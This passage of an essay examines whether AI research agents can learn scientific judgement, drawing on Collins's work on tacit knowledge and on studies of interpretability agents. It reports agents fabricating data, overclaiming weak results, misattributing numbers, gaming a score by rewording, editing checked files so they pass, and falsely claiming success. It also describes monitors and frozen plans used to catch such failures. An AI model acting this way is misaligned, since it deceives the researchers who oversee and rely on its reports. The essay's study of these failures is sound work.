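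This is only one success, and there was no attempt without the file to compare it with. But the lessons are the kind that someone can state in a sentence after a failure reveals them, like the need to keep the lead short in the TEA laser.

Practice doesn't always improve the file. In the simulated robot tasks of *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), tests detected no improvement in first drafts when agents practised before writing instead of writing immediately. The agents could read the simulator's source code, which may have given them most of the information they would have gained from practice. The files did improve measurably when agents revised them in later sessions. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that an agent did better with its own skills (85.2%) than with human-written ones (81.2%), but only on the tasks for which it had managed to produce a skill.

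An agent can also fit a skill too closely to the few tasks it practices on. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested methods that mostly rewrite a skill after each round of practice. Of 21 skills that improved results on the practice tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same type, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. In one case, rewriting changed a rule from creating a summary file when the task required one to creating one every time, and the success rate rose by five points on the practice tasks but fell by five on new ones.

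Piao and colleagues got better results by keeping only a general guide on how to write skills and having the model write a new skill for each task. Their agents wrote these skills before starting work, so timing can't be the only thing that matters. The agents could also check their output and retry once, which the other methods didn't allow.

Models can make an expert's written instructions less effective by tidying them up. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert skills 30 times without any feedback on how well the skills worked. Pass rates on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after 30. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, which is what the models scored with no skill.

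They also asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. Pieces of the expert's advice that appeared in all ten survived the 30 rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for those that appeared in none. The rewrites had mostly dropped advice the models didn't produce on their own, and on SkillsBench, restoring it recovered most of the loss. Marking those pieces in the original file, without changing its wording, raised the pass rate by 4.8 points.

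An expert could also ask the agent for its own version of the instructions before writing hers. She could then see what it already knows and spend her effort on the rest. This would help with what Collins calls mismatched salience.

### What a reliable score can replace

The August agents could train and score a method in about an hour, and a team often tried more than 150, whereas a human researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea was any good. Agents that can test ideas this quickly have less need for the judgement to reject bad ones in advance. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, which seems plausible on these problems. Written advice about what to try first could therefore add little, although facts the agents didn't know could still save them time.

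Somebody still had to choose what to score, and that choice mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues ran one team against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team hadn't used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

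The researchers avoided this in the main experiment by using a varied set of benchmarks. Before accepting one, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour they wanted to study. The agents didn't need this judgement because the researchers had built it into the scoring program. Collins's turnkey devices work the same way. Interpretability researchers have no such program for deciding whether an odd plot deserves a week of work.

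## Can agents pick up judgement without written rules?

Few researchers learned their judgement from rules. They learned it by working beside people who had it, seeing many cases and finding out which of their guesses were right. A language model also learns from a huge number of cases, so it might pick up some of this judgement without anyone stating it. Harry Collins has argued for decades about what machines can learn this way, and his later work divides tacit knowledge into types with that question in mind.

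### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. It includes two of the five kinds he had identified earlier, concealed knowledge and mismatched salience. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in it.

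In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason" and that people can write it down a bit at a time. He thinks somebody could in principle explain somatic knowledge too. He sees no way to explain collective knowledge by small steps from what we know now, though he allows that a genius might one day do it.

One of his examples is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but someone still has to judge how far a loaf can fall short of the ideal and remain acceptable, which depends on what people expect of bread. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting an opponent with a baseball bat, but everyone in the sport knows this wouldn't count.

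Interpretability research requires little physical skill. Much of its craft is relational, such as knowing which way to copy activations. Whether a new circuit is worth finding looks more like collective knowledge. By 2025 Nanda regarded much circuit analysis as a past fad, although the circuits hadn't changed. A skill file could record the field's current opinion, but somebody would have to notice when that opinion changed.

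### From expert systems to neural networks

In the 1980s and 1990s, AI researchers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules for programs called expert systems. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that this approach described a community's practice from the outside. The rules also stayed fixed while the practice changed. A skill file has the same two weaknesses, but the model reading it already has some of the skill.

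The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that experts don't work by following rules. He argued that a chess grandmaster sees the whole position at once, whereas the programs of the time worked through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. To everyone's surprise, according to Collins, programs won by searching only a little further ahead and estimating the strength of each position, so a machine can evidently match an expert without using the expert's method.

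Lowney (2026) points out in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus and Collins also claimed computers would never drive in traffic. Dreyfus argued that driving depends on skills nobody can write down as the explicit instructions a computer requires. He may have been right about the skills, but a neural network learns from examples rather than from explicit instructions.

Collins used language to illustrate uncognisable knowledge, and language models have learned to write fluent English although nobody gave them its rules. He accepts that they come much closer to human socialisation than expert systems did. His own work gives him a further reason to take them seriously. He argues that people can learn to talk and judge like specialists by immersing themselves in the language of a specialism, without practising the specialism itself. He calls this interactional expertise.

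Philosophers disagree about whether what a model has counts as knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Collins reserves the word "knowledge" for people, and thinks that a machine that performs a skill makes the skill explicit, because somebody could analyse the machine. Lowney replies that networks, much like people, combine their inputs in ways that rules describe only roughly. A network's weights fully record whatever judgement it has, but nobody can yet read them well enough to turn that judgement into advice.

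### What Collins thinks language models still lack

Collins's main remaining objection is that models learn from the wrong material. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a test in which Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called the paper professionally done, but the physicists chose not to study it. They hadn't heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and they recognised a kind of attack on relativity that their field had stopped taking seriously.

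Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within small groups whose members trust each other and restrict who joins. Models learn from text rather than from those conversations, and little is written about an idea when it is new. Relational knowledge is also scarce in text at first, because scientists keep inventing things and talk about the tricks before they publish them. Writing down today's tricks would therefore leave out the ones scientists develop later.

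Some of the physicists' reasons seem learnable from text, such as an author's record or a journal's frequent self-citation. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might happen to find similar criteria. But they worry that a model relying on what is common in the literature would reject every radical idea, whereas physicists sometimes consider a wild claim because they respect the person making it.

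Collins and Thorne also doubt that models are getting better at reasoning. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a deliberately silly version of the Monty Hall puzzle, which is about a prize behind one of three doors. About a year later, models could solve it. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had since written about the puzzle or corrected the models by hand. When they invented a new version, models and people again gave starkly different answers. Their explanation may well be right for particular puzzles, but it doesn't account well for the recent gains on unpublished research problems described below.

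They concede that a model that handles speech could join a group of physicists and learn from their conversation, as Collins did for 45 years, though it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacks. They also consider it dangerous to let models learn from uncontrolled speech, because scientific groups depend on keeping unreliable voices out. A laboratory could avoid most of that danger by giving an agent transcripts of its own meetings. Interpretability researchers also argue publicly, in forum threads and recorded research sessions, more than the physicists in Collins's account do, so a model can already read some of their shop talk.

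### Predicting which idea will work

Research taste includes choosing between two ideas before testing them, and experiments later show which choice was right. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained model with experts on this kind of choice. Given descriptions of two ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, with the results removed, the model and the experts had to predict which idea had performed better on more benchmarks.

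They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search for related papers. Every published test pair included at least one idea that appeared after the model's original training data ended. For the human comparison, five researchers who knew the topic judged each of 45 pairs. They took about nine minutes per pair, and 68% of the researchers had published on their topic.

| Who predicted | Test | Correct |
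|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without the extra training | 1,585 published pairs | 51.4% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 1,585 published pairs | 77.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 45 harder pairs | 64.4% (29 pairs) |
| Majority of five experts | 45 harder pairs | 48.9% (22 pairs) |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 harder pairs | 60.0% (27 pairs) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6% (21 pairs) |

Picking the best experts after seeing their scores overstates their ability, but the model still got only two more pairs right than they did. The unpublished result is also uncertain, because random guessing would get at least 21 of 33 right about 8% of the time. The large test gives much stronger evidence that training improved the model. The experts' low score mostly shows how little anyone can tell from a written summary in nine minutes, whereas in their own work they could run a small trial first.

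A later study got a similar result with a far smaller model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it again when the two ideas were swapped, so guessing at random each time would score about 25%, and guessing once and keeping the answer would score 50%. The model got 77.1% right, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. On newer leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis, its score fell to 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5's there. The model's judgement therefore seems to have been fairly specific to the field it learned from.

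### Answers taught more than reasons did

Both studies are relevant to written instructions because they compared training on answers alone with training on explanations. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% when Wen, Si and colleagues trained it on reasoning that led to the right answer, and 77.0% when they trained it on the answers alone. But GPT-4.1 had written the reasoning itself and was close to chance at the task, so many of its explanations were probably bad.

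Mule and colleagues tried two better sources of training data. They trained their model on explanations from research papers of why one method beat another, and it scored 37.5%. They had only 170 such examples, so the score is weak evidence about the value of the explanations. They also tried 2,738 examples with reasoning from GPT-5, again keeping only reasoning that reached the right answer. That model scored 25.5%, about the same as before training.

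Mule and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct answers, and it did learn to give reasons along with its predictions. This training raised the accuracy of the version that had started from the papers' explanations to about 71%. But the reasons weren't always real. One version tended to say an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Another stopped giving reasons partway through training, and after a penalty for short answers was added, it repeated the same few sentences.

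These models learned a kind of judgement that nobody had written down, and they couldn't reliably put it into words themselves. Neither team tested reasons that a good judge had recorded before seeing the result, though such reasons are closer to what a mentor supplies. Training also changes the model's weights, which a skill file can't do. A laboratory could still train a small predictor on past results for its agents to consult, much as a newcomer asks a supervisor to rate ten ideas.

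### Learning what scientists like

Other researchers train models on scientists' preferences. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong and colleagues treat taste as the shared verdict of a community, an idea they trace to Hume and Kant. They use citations to measure it. Their model Scientific Judge picks the better of two papers, and a second model, Scientific Thinker, learns to propose ideas that fit this judgement. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) focuses instead on the taste of individual scientists.

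Citations measure what a community pays attention to, including its fads. A judge trained on interpretability papers when circuit analysis was popular would probably have recommended more of it. It would have learned what the field collectively knew at a certain date, and would need retraining to keep up.

Models without special training do poorly at judging finished papers. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten models on 300 papers from six disciplines. Structured tools helped more than any other single change, raising the scores of three Qwen models and Claude Fable 5 from roughly 20–33 to 47–52, but only from grade E to grade D.

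### Designing experiments and choosing directions

The strongest evidence that models have some research judgement comes from tests in which they choose the experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated this skill from programming by having the model under test propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. They wrote eight AI research problems from scratch and kept them private. They also recruited 24 experts, who used the same coding agent and had the same limit as the models, 40 hours on one high-end GPU.

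Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how little computing time a researcher needed to reach a given score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The comparison was fairly unfavourable to the models, because it used the average of each model's six attempts but only the best human attempt on each problem. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The ratio of their final scores to the experts' doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

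These problems had no published solutions, so the improvement can't have come from new text about them, which is the explanation Collins and Thorne's account would suggest. Models could still have learned from papers on similar work. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems for the models, deliberately picking ones that were easy to score and gave quick feedback.

Models did much worse when they had to choose what to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four AI fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with the papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. They also measured how closely the human papers resembled one another. The agents' proposals resembled the human papers about 26% as closely in the literature they cited and 18% as closely in their ideas. The proposals often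 shared a problem or motivation with a human paper, but seldom the concrete approach or research plan.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether written material could substitute for belonging to the field. They gave some agents a map of the field's common tasks and methods, with the share of recent papers on each, and let others read proposals from earlier rounds. Neither closed much of the gap, and increasing the number of proposals by up to 17 times didn't either. This fits Collins's view that a community's sense of direction is hard to learn from its documents.

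Comparing AI proposals with published papers gives weaker evidence about the quality of the ideas. A good proposal might resemble nothing that people published, and several of the models were small, cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most in expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. These ratings were still forecasts, and the experts in the 2025 study forecast no better than chance when choosing between two published ideas.

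### Are papers poor teachers?

If agents can learn from cases, the choice of cases matters. People often complain that papers are poor teaching material because they leave out the failures. Wen and colleagues, who built Anthropic's automated researchers, agree and suggest that agents can help. An agent records every dead end by default, and later agents could search these logs or train on them.

The prediction studies suggest the complaint is only partly right. Their models learned a lot from published results, because a paper usually reports the methods that did worse as well as the best one. The amount of detail also mattered. In a smaller test by Wen, Si and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without any papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of full papers. Abstracts made the model favour older ideas, and they leave out most of the comparisons between methods.

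However, nearly every idea in those papers had worked well enough to be published. The trained model was also tested on 33 unpublished pairs, from a project in which researchers carried out ideas whether or not they succeeded. It scored 63.6% on these, compared with 77.0% on published pairs. The drop would fit with the worst ideas being left out of papers, but 33 pairs are too few to be sure, and the topics also differed.

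Papers also leave out ordinary details. An essay on the blog Nintil lists what a reader couldn't repeat from a gene therapy study in mice. The study doesn't name the anaesthetic, and says only that the control mice ate a "normal diet". Logs would preserve such details only if somebody or something recorded them. The essay's other example is Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons that took years and millions of dollars to recreate from the original instructions. An impurity turned out to be essential, which nobody on the original team had known.

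### Cases, logs and memory files

The essay on Nintil proposes that large libraries of examples, each with its context, could replace part of an apprenticeship. A cook who can't explain when a steak is done can still teach it on video because viewers can see the steak, whereas a video of somebody meditating would teach very little. Interpretability is closer to cooking, since its plots, code and results are visible. A useful case might show a plot, what an experienced researcher suspected and what the next experiment found. The essay presents this as an untested hypothesis. The prediction studies support only part of it, because their models were trained on thousands of answers instead of reading a few rich cases.

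A log also needs to show why an attempt failed. Wen and colleagues considered a search program that keeps or drops ideas by score. If a training run fails because its updates become too large, such a program may abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training log can see the cause, change a setting and try again. If a log lists failed ideas without their causes, later agents could therefore avoid ideas that are good.

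Agents can also keep memory files, where they write notes for later sessions. Collins complained in 2024 that ChatGPT kept nothing from a conversation once it ended, so it couldn't keep learning from a changing society. A memory file partly fixes this, but the agent has to notice which lessons matter. When models repeatedly rewrote skill files without feedback, they tended to drop the advice they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Keeping the original log with the notes would let someone recover what the agent left out.

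### Taste or variety?

Wen and colleagues doubt that agents need taste on problems that a program can score. They write that if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". For example, training a model on its own predictions may work better than estimating the probability that each training label is correct, even if the latter sounds elegant. A team that tries both methods doesn't need to know in advance which is better.

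This works when each attempt takes little time. The researchers who carried out the unpublished ideas spent an average of 103 hours on each. At that rate, a person working full time would need nearly eight years to get through the 150 methods that one of Anthropic's teams might try. Agents work faster, but some experiments need long training runs whoever designs them. When attempts are slow, even imperfect judgement about which ideas to try saves a lot of time. Suppose an agent compares four ideas in a knockout and picks the better of each pair 77% of the time. The best idea would win both its rounds 59% of the time (0.77 × 0.77), compared with 25% if the agent chose at random.

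Variety also requires a way to recognise the best result, and Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck. A team of agents could write a hundred explanations of one attention head overnight. Tests on new prompts would eliminate many, but several might pass, and a prediction score wouldn't show which of those, if any, contain something researchers need to know about the model.

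## How can anyone tell whether an agent's finding is right?

Whenever an agent reports what part of a model does, interpretability researchers face a problem that Collins calls the experimenter's regress. He described it using a dispute among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. Builders of the TEA laser, working at about the same time, knew they had succeeded when the beam made a wall smoke, but the physicists had no such sign.

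### Seven signals a day

General relativity predicts gravitational waves, which should make a solid object vibrate very slightly as they pass. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland isolated a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. In 1969 he announced that he was detecting about seven peaks a day in the signal. Waves that strong would have meant the universe was burning itself up, so other physicists were sceptical. Six groups built their own detectors and found nothing.

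Those failures count against Weber only if the six detectors worked. Feiten notes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides on Collins's account, that Weber criticised all six experiments and his critics found fault with five of them.

Physicists have to build a good detector to learn whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth. To check that the detector is good, they have to see whether it gives the right result, but whether that result is a signal or no signal depends on whether such waves reach the Earth. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, traces this circle to tacit knowledge. Experiments take skill that nobody can fully specify, so the result is the only reliable sign that somebody did the experiment properly.

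A physicist can try to escape the circle by testing the detector on a known signal. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Weber's preferred analysis couldn't pick up such pulses. A programming error had also produced false matches between his two detectors, and he had reported matches between recordings made four hours apart. The philosopher Allan Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results.

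Collins replies that the pulses didn't have to end the dispute, because Weber could have argued that an electrical pulse doesn't affect a bar the way a gravitational wave does. He denies saying that the critics behaved irrationally. In a 2016 joint paper, Franklin and Collins agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, and disagree mainly about historical method and what particular scientists intended.

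Franklin's evidence against Weber is strong, and much of it came from checking how the announced results were produced. The other groups exchanged data and programs, and tried Weber's own procedure on their recordings. One critic described Weber trying many thresholds and ways of processing the same data until a peak appeared. Franklin and Collins point out that this isn't an eyewitness account, but the practice it describes is a real danger. Each analysis of pure noise has a 0.27% chance of producing a three-standard-deviation peak, so 1,000 independent analyses should produce about three.

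### No answer key for a circuit

Unlike Weber's critics, interpretability researchers can rerun an experiment on exactly the same model and change any part of the model to see what happens. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents for reasons like these. But he thinks the main difficulty had shifted by 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work.

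Rerunning an experiment shows whether the agent reported its numbers correctly, but the numbers may not mean what the agent thinks. If an agent finds no circuit for sarcasm, the model may not have one, or the agent may have searched badly. If two agents describe the same attention head differently, one may be wrong, or each may have seen only part of what it does. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the researcher has to judge the experiment and its result together.

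### What Scribe found and where it went wrong

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of work with an agent called Scribe, which runs experiments in a notebook that keeps code, results and comments together. In an early trial, researchers gave Scribe a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it chose responds to DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in their own paper on Evo 2.

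Goodfire could recognise this success because people had already made the discovery. In other work, Scribe and similar agents made three kinds of error that were harder to spot in a finished write-up.

- They took shortcuts. An agent that couldn't fix a bug or download a dataset sometimes invented data, for example by plotting the trend it expected to see.
- They presented weak results flatteringly. One agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines how many of a classifier's detections are right with how many of the true cases it finds. If half the cases are true, tossing a coin scores about 0.5 and answering "yes" every time scores 0.67.
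- They took bugs for breakthroughs. An agent might make a mistake that produced 100% accuracy and accept the result.

Goodfire argues that researchers learn from experience when to give up and when to doubt a result, and that these skills are "impossible to quantify or to precisely describe in general terms". That may be true of the general skill, but a skill file could still include rules to look for a bug whenever accuracy is perfect, to compare every score with the score expected from guessing, and never to replace missing data. An agent following those three rules would probably have caught every example above.

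They wouldn't catch a bug that produced 93% accuracy on a task where 70% would be surprising. To doubt that result, an agent needs some idea of how hard the task should be, which differs from task to task. Deciding when to stop also depends on the task. With Nanda's two-hour limit, a researcher knows when to reconsider, but not whether the next attempt is likely to work.

### Later models still overclaim

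Goodfire expected many of these errors to disappear as models improved. These errors were still common in August 2026, when Fei, Liu and colleagues published *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Experts sorted the failures into 45 patterns, and the same patterns recurred in all eight. Some agents claimed results their code didn't produce, or described methods they had never run.

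Fei and colleagues trace the failures to a common weakness in the agents, which don't reliably check what they have written against what they found or ask whether their approach was sound. They attribute this weakness to the models rather than the surrounding software, but their evidence for that is limited because each model ran in only one program, and six of the eight ran in the same one.

Other work describes similar behaviour. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses in which agents made placeholder data after their experiments failed and reported results as if the analysis had worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts found the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to find a new approach after experiments proved those hypotheses wrong.

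Agents may invent results less often than it seems. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 papers that agents had written for a public benchmark. An AI judge had passed only 21 of them on integrity. The researchers traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

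A program that only checked whether a reported number appeared somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, so a reader has to check which run produced each number. Even a correctly attributed number can mislead if the agent got it the way Weber is said to have found his peaks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all.

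### Published explanations as an answer key

One way to test an interpretability agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published circuits of eight to 64 attention heads each. Two came from the task with John and Mary, in different models. The other four came from tasks in which a model had to complete a range of years, form an acronym, name an object's colour, or remember which box held an object. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a published description.

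The agent's conclusions came fairly close to the experts', but so did those of a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and explained them in one pass. Haklay and colleagues looked more closely and found that agreement with experts was a poor guide to research quality.

In some cases the published answer was doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent can therefore lose marks for a more accurate description when it is graded against such an answer.

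The score also didn't measure how the agent reached its answer. The agent had designed sensible new experiments, such as checking whether a head responded only to verbs of giving, or whether it responded to companies as it did to people. The one-pass system scored about as well even though it couldn't test anything.

Claude's memory of published answers was also easy to miss. When asked directly, it could list the heads in the John and Mary circuit by number and say what each did, but it never mentioned recognising the task during the research. It mostly used its own wording and still made mistakes, so a reader of its transcripts would have had little reason to suspect that it remembered the published answer.

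Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled versions of them. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it was using the evidence. With less scrambling, its accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible.

### Swapping heads instead

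Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, the researchers exchange the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to and, separately, the weights that determine what it outputs. They measure how much the model's predictions change each time and use the average as the distance between the two heads.

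They then check whether the heads that an agent has grouped together are close to one another, using a standard measure called the silhouette score. For each head:

score = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A score near 0 means the head fits both groups about equally well, and a negative score means it fits the other group better. The figures below are averages for five of the six circuits.

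| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Boxes and objects | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better than chance on all five circuits, and its best run beat the experts on three. On four, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the experts', which suggests that the test measures something real.

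The regress recurs in the coloured objects task, where the experts scored only 0.02. It is unclear from the score whether they grouped the heads poorly or the test missed what those heads have in common. The test also checks only the grouping, which is half of an explanation, so an agent could group every head correctly and still describe every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

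### A score that penalises careful explanations

Another way to check an explanation without published answers is to test whether it predicts a model's activations. Delphi, a widely used tool, does this for the features of sparse autoencoders. It shows a language model passages that activate a feature and asks it to describe the feature. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages, and which words in them, activate the feature.

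Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations for 50 features by hand and judged 19 of them (38%) faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow in edge cases. Seven described the text that activates the feature, although the feature's main role was to influence the model's next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

They then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses and asked experienced interpretability researchers to write explanations too. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all three sets of explanations on 27 features.

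| Who wrote the explanation | Correct on passages | Correct on words |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

Individual cases suggest that the experts' explanations were more useful than their scores, which were close to the 50% expected from guessing. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on passages. The expert had noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but scored 59%. For another, the expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications, which scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

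Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the features limit the scores, because many features can't be explained cleanly in one sentence. The scoring method seems at least as likely a cause. It measures how easily a small model can apply a description, so it favours short descriptions over ones with the necessary qualifications. Giving the experts' explanations to a stronger model, or to people, would help to tell the two causes apart.

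The claim that the experts' explanations were better also needs some caution, because the experts wrote them to meet criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose, and no independent test shows that those criteria are right. Even so, a score on which experts do little better than guessing is a poor basis for deciding whether agents can replace them.

The score also affected how the agent worked. The agent could change a feature's strength and watch the model's output, which would have revealed features that influence the next word. It seldom did, because the results didn't raise its score. In one run, it reworded an explanation 45 times, trying to gain two points, without running another experiment.

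*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses the same seven measures to guide its agent's revisions and to judge them. A revised explanation ranked above the first draft for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model. But each first draft was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that the revisions are better. Some examples are more convincing. In one, the first draft described a feature as responding to phrases about understanding technology, and the agent found while revising it that the feature responds to informal French.

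### Critic agents

Goodfire reduces errors by having other agents look for them. One critic reviews finished experiments, another watches the work as it happens and can interrupt, and a third answers the researcher's questions about a session in progress. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Using a different model as the critic makes sense because the same model may miss the same mistakes.

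Critics have biases too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated AI-written papers and marked down statements that admitted risks. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the benchmark papers, it passed twice as many as the official judge. But both judges ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order, so critics may be better at comparing agents than at judging how many papers are sound.

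A critic also needs more than the finished report. Fei and colleagues compared AI judges with human experts on 50 runs. A judge that read only the transcript caught 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, while one that could open every file and run the code caught 80.7%.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a critic of this kind for interpretability, called MechEvalAgent. It applies three tests:

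1. Coherence: do the plan, the code and the conclusions agree with one another?
2. Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh agent get the same results without seeing the report?
3. Generalizability: do the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task?

The test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 projects: ten agent replications of published work, ten open-ended agent studies and ten code repositories from human researchers. The agents ran on Scribe. Human experts found 87 problems in the projects, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the experts had missed. Versions of MechEvalAgent that couldn't run code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the full version.

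Some of the problems were serious. One agent claimed its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the John and Mary task. On its own, the circuit should have reproduced most of the model's preference for the right name, but it reproduced −4.2% of it, which means it slightly favored the wrong one. In another study, disabling the supposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random parts of the model.

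The 51 extra problems probably include some false alarms, because MechEvalAgent examined each project three times and counted even a single failure. The experts rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they had read its reasons first, which may have swayed them.

MechEvalAgent also sometimes broke its instructions in early trials by editing the files it was checking so that they would pass. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a similar case, in which an agent claimed success on all eight tasks although none had passed verification. The false claims stopped only when the software enforced the checks. Enforcing a rule in software, where possible, seems safer than writing it in a skill file.

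### Plans frozen before the results

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper before it trained a model. The paper explained the method, the reasons for it, the data and the settings, but contained no results. One monitor checked the code for rule-breaking, and another rejected the code if it differed materially from the paper's description. The software then locked the paper so the agent couldn't change its stated reasons to suit the outcome.

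This would have helped with Weber, who could have announced his threshold before looking at the data. An agent could still try 150 methods and report one that worked by luck, but this leaves a record of all 150, so a reader can allow for that.

An interpretability agent could do the same once it has a hypothesis, by writing down which heads it expects to matter and what result would prove the hypothesis wrong. During exploration, it has no plan to freeze yet. A frozen plan can also be bad. Orchestra Research's test for induction heads, for example, would have passed this check because the code does what the file describes.

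### Tests the agent never sees

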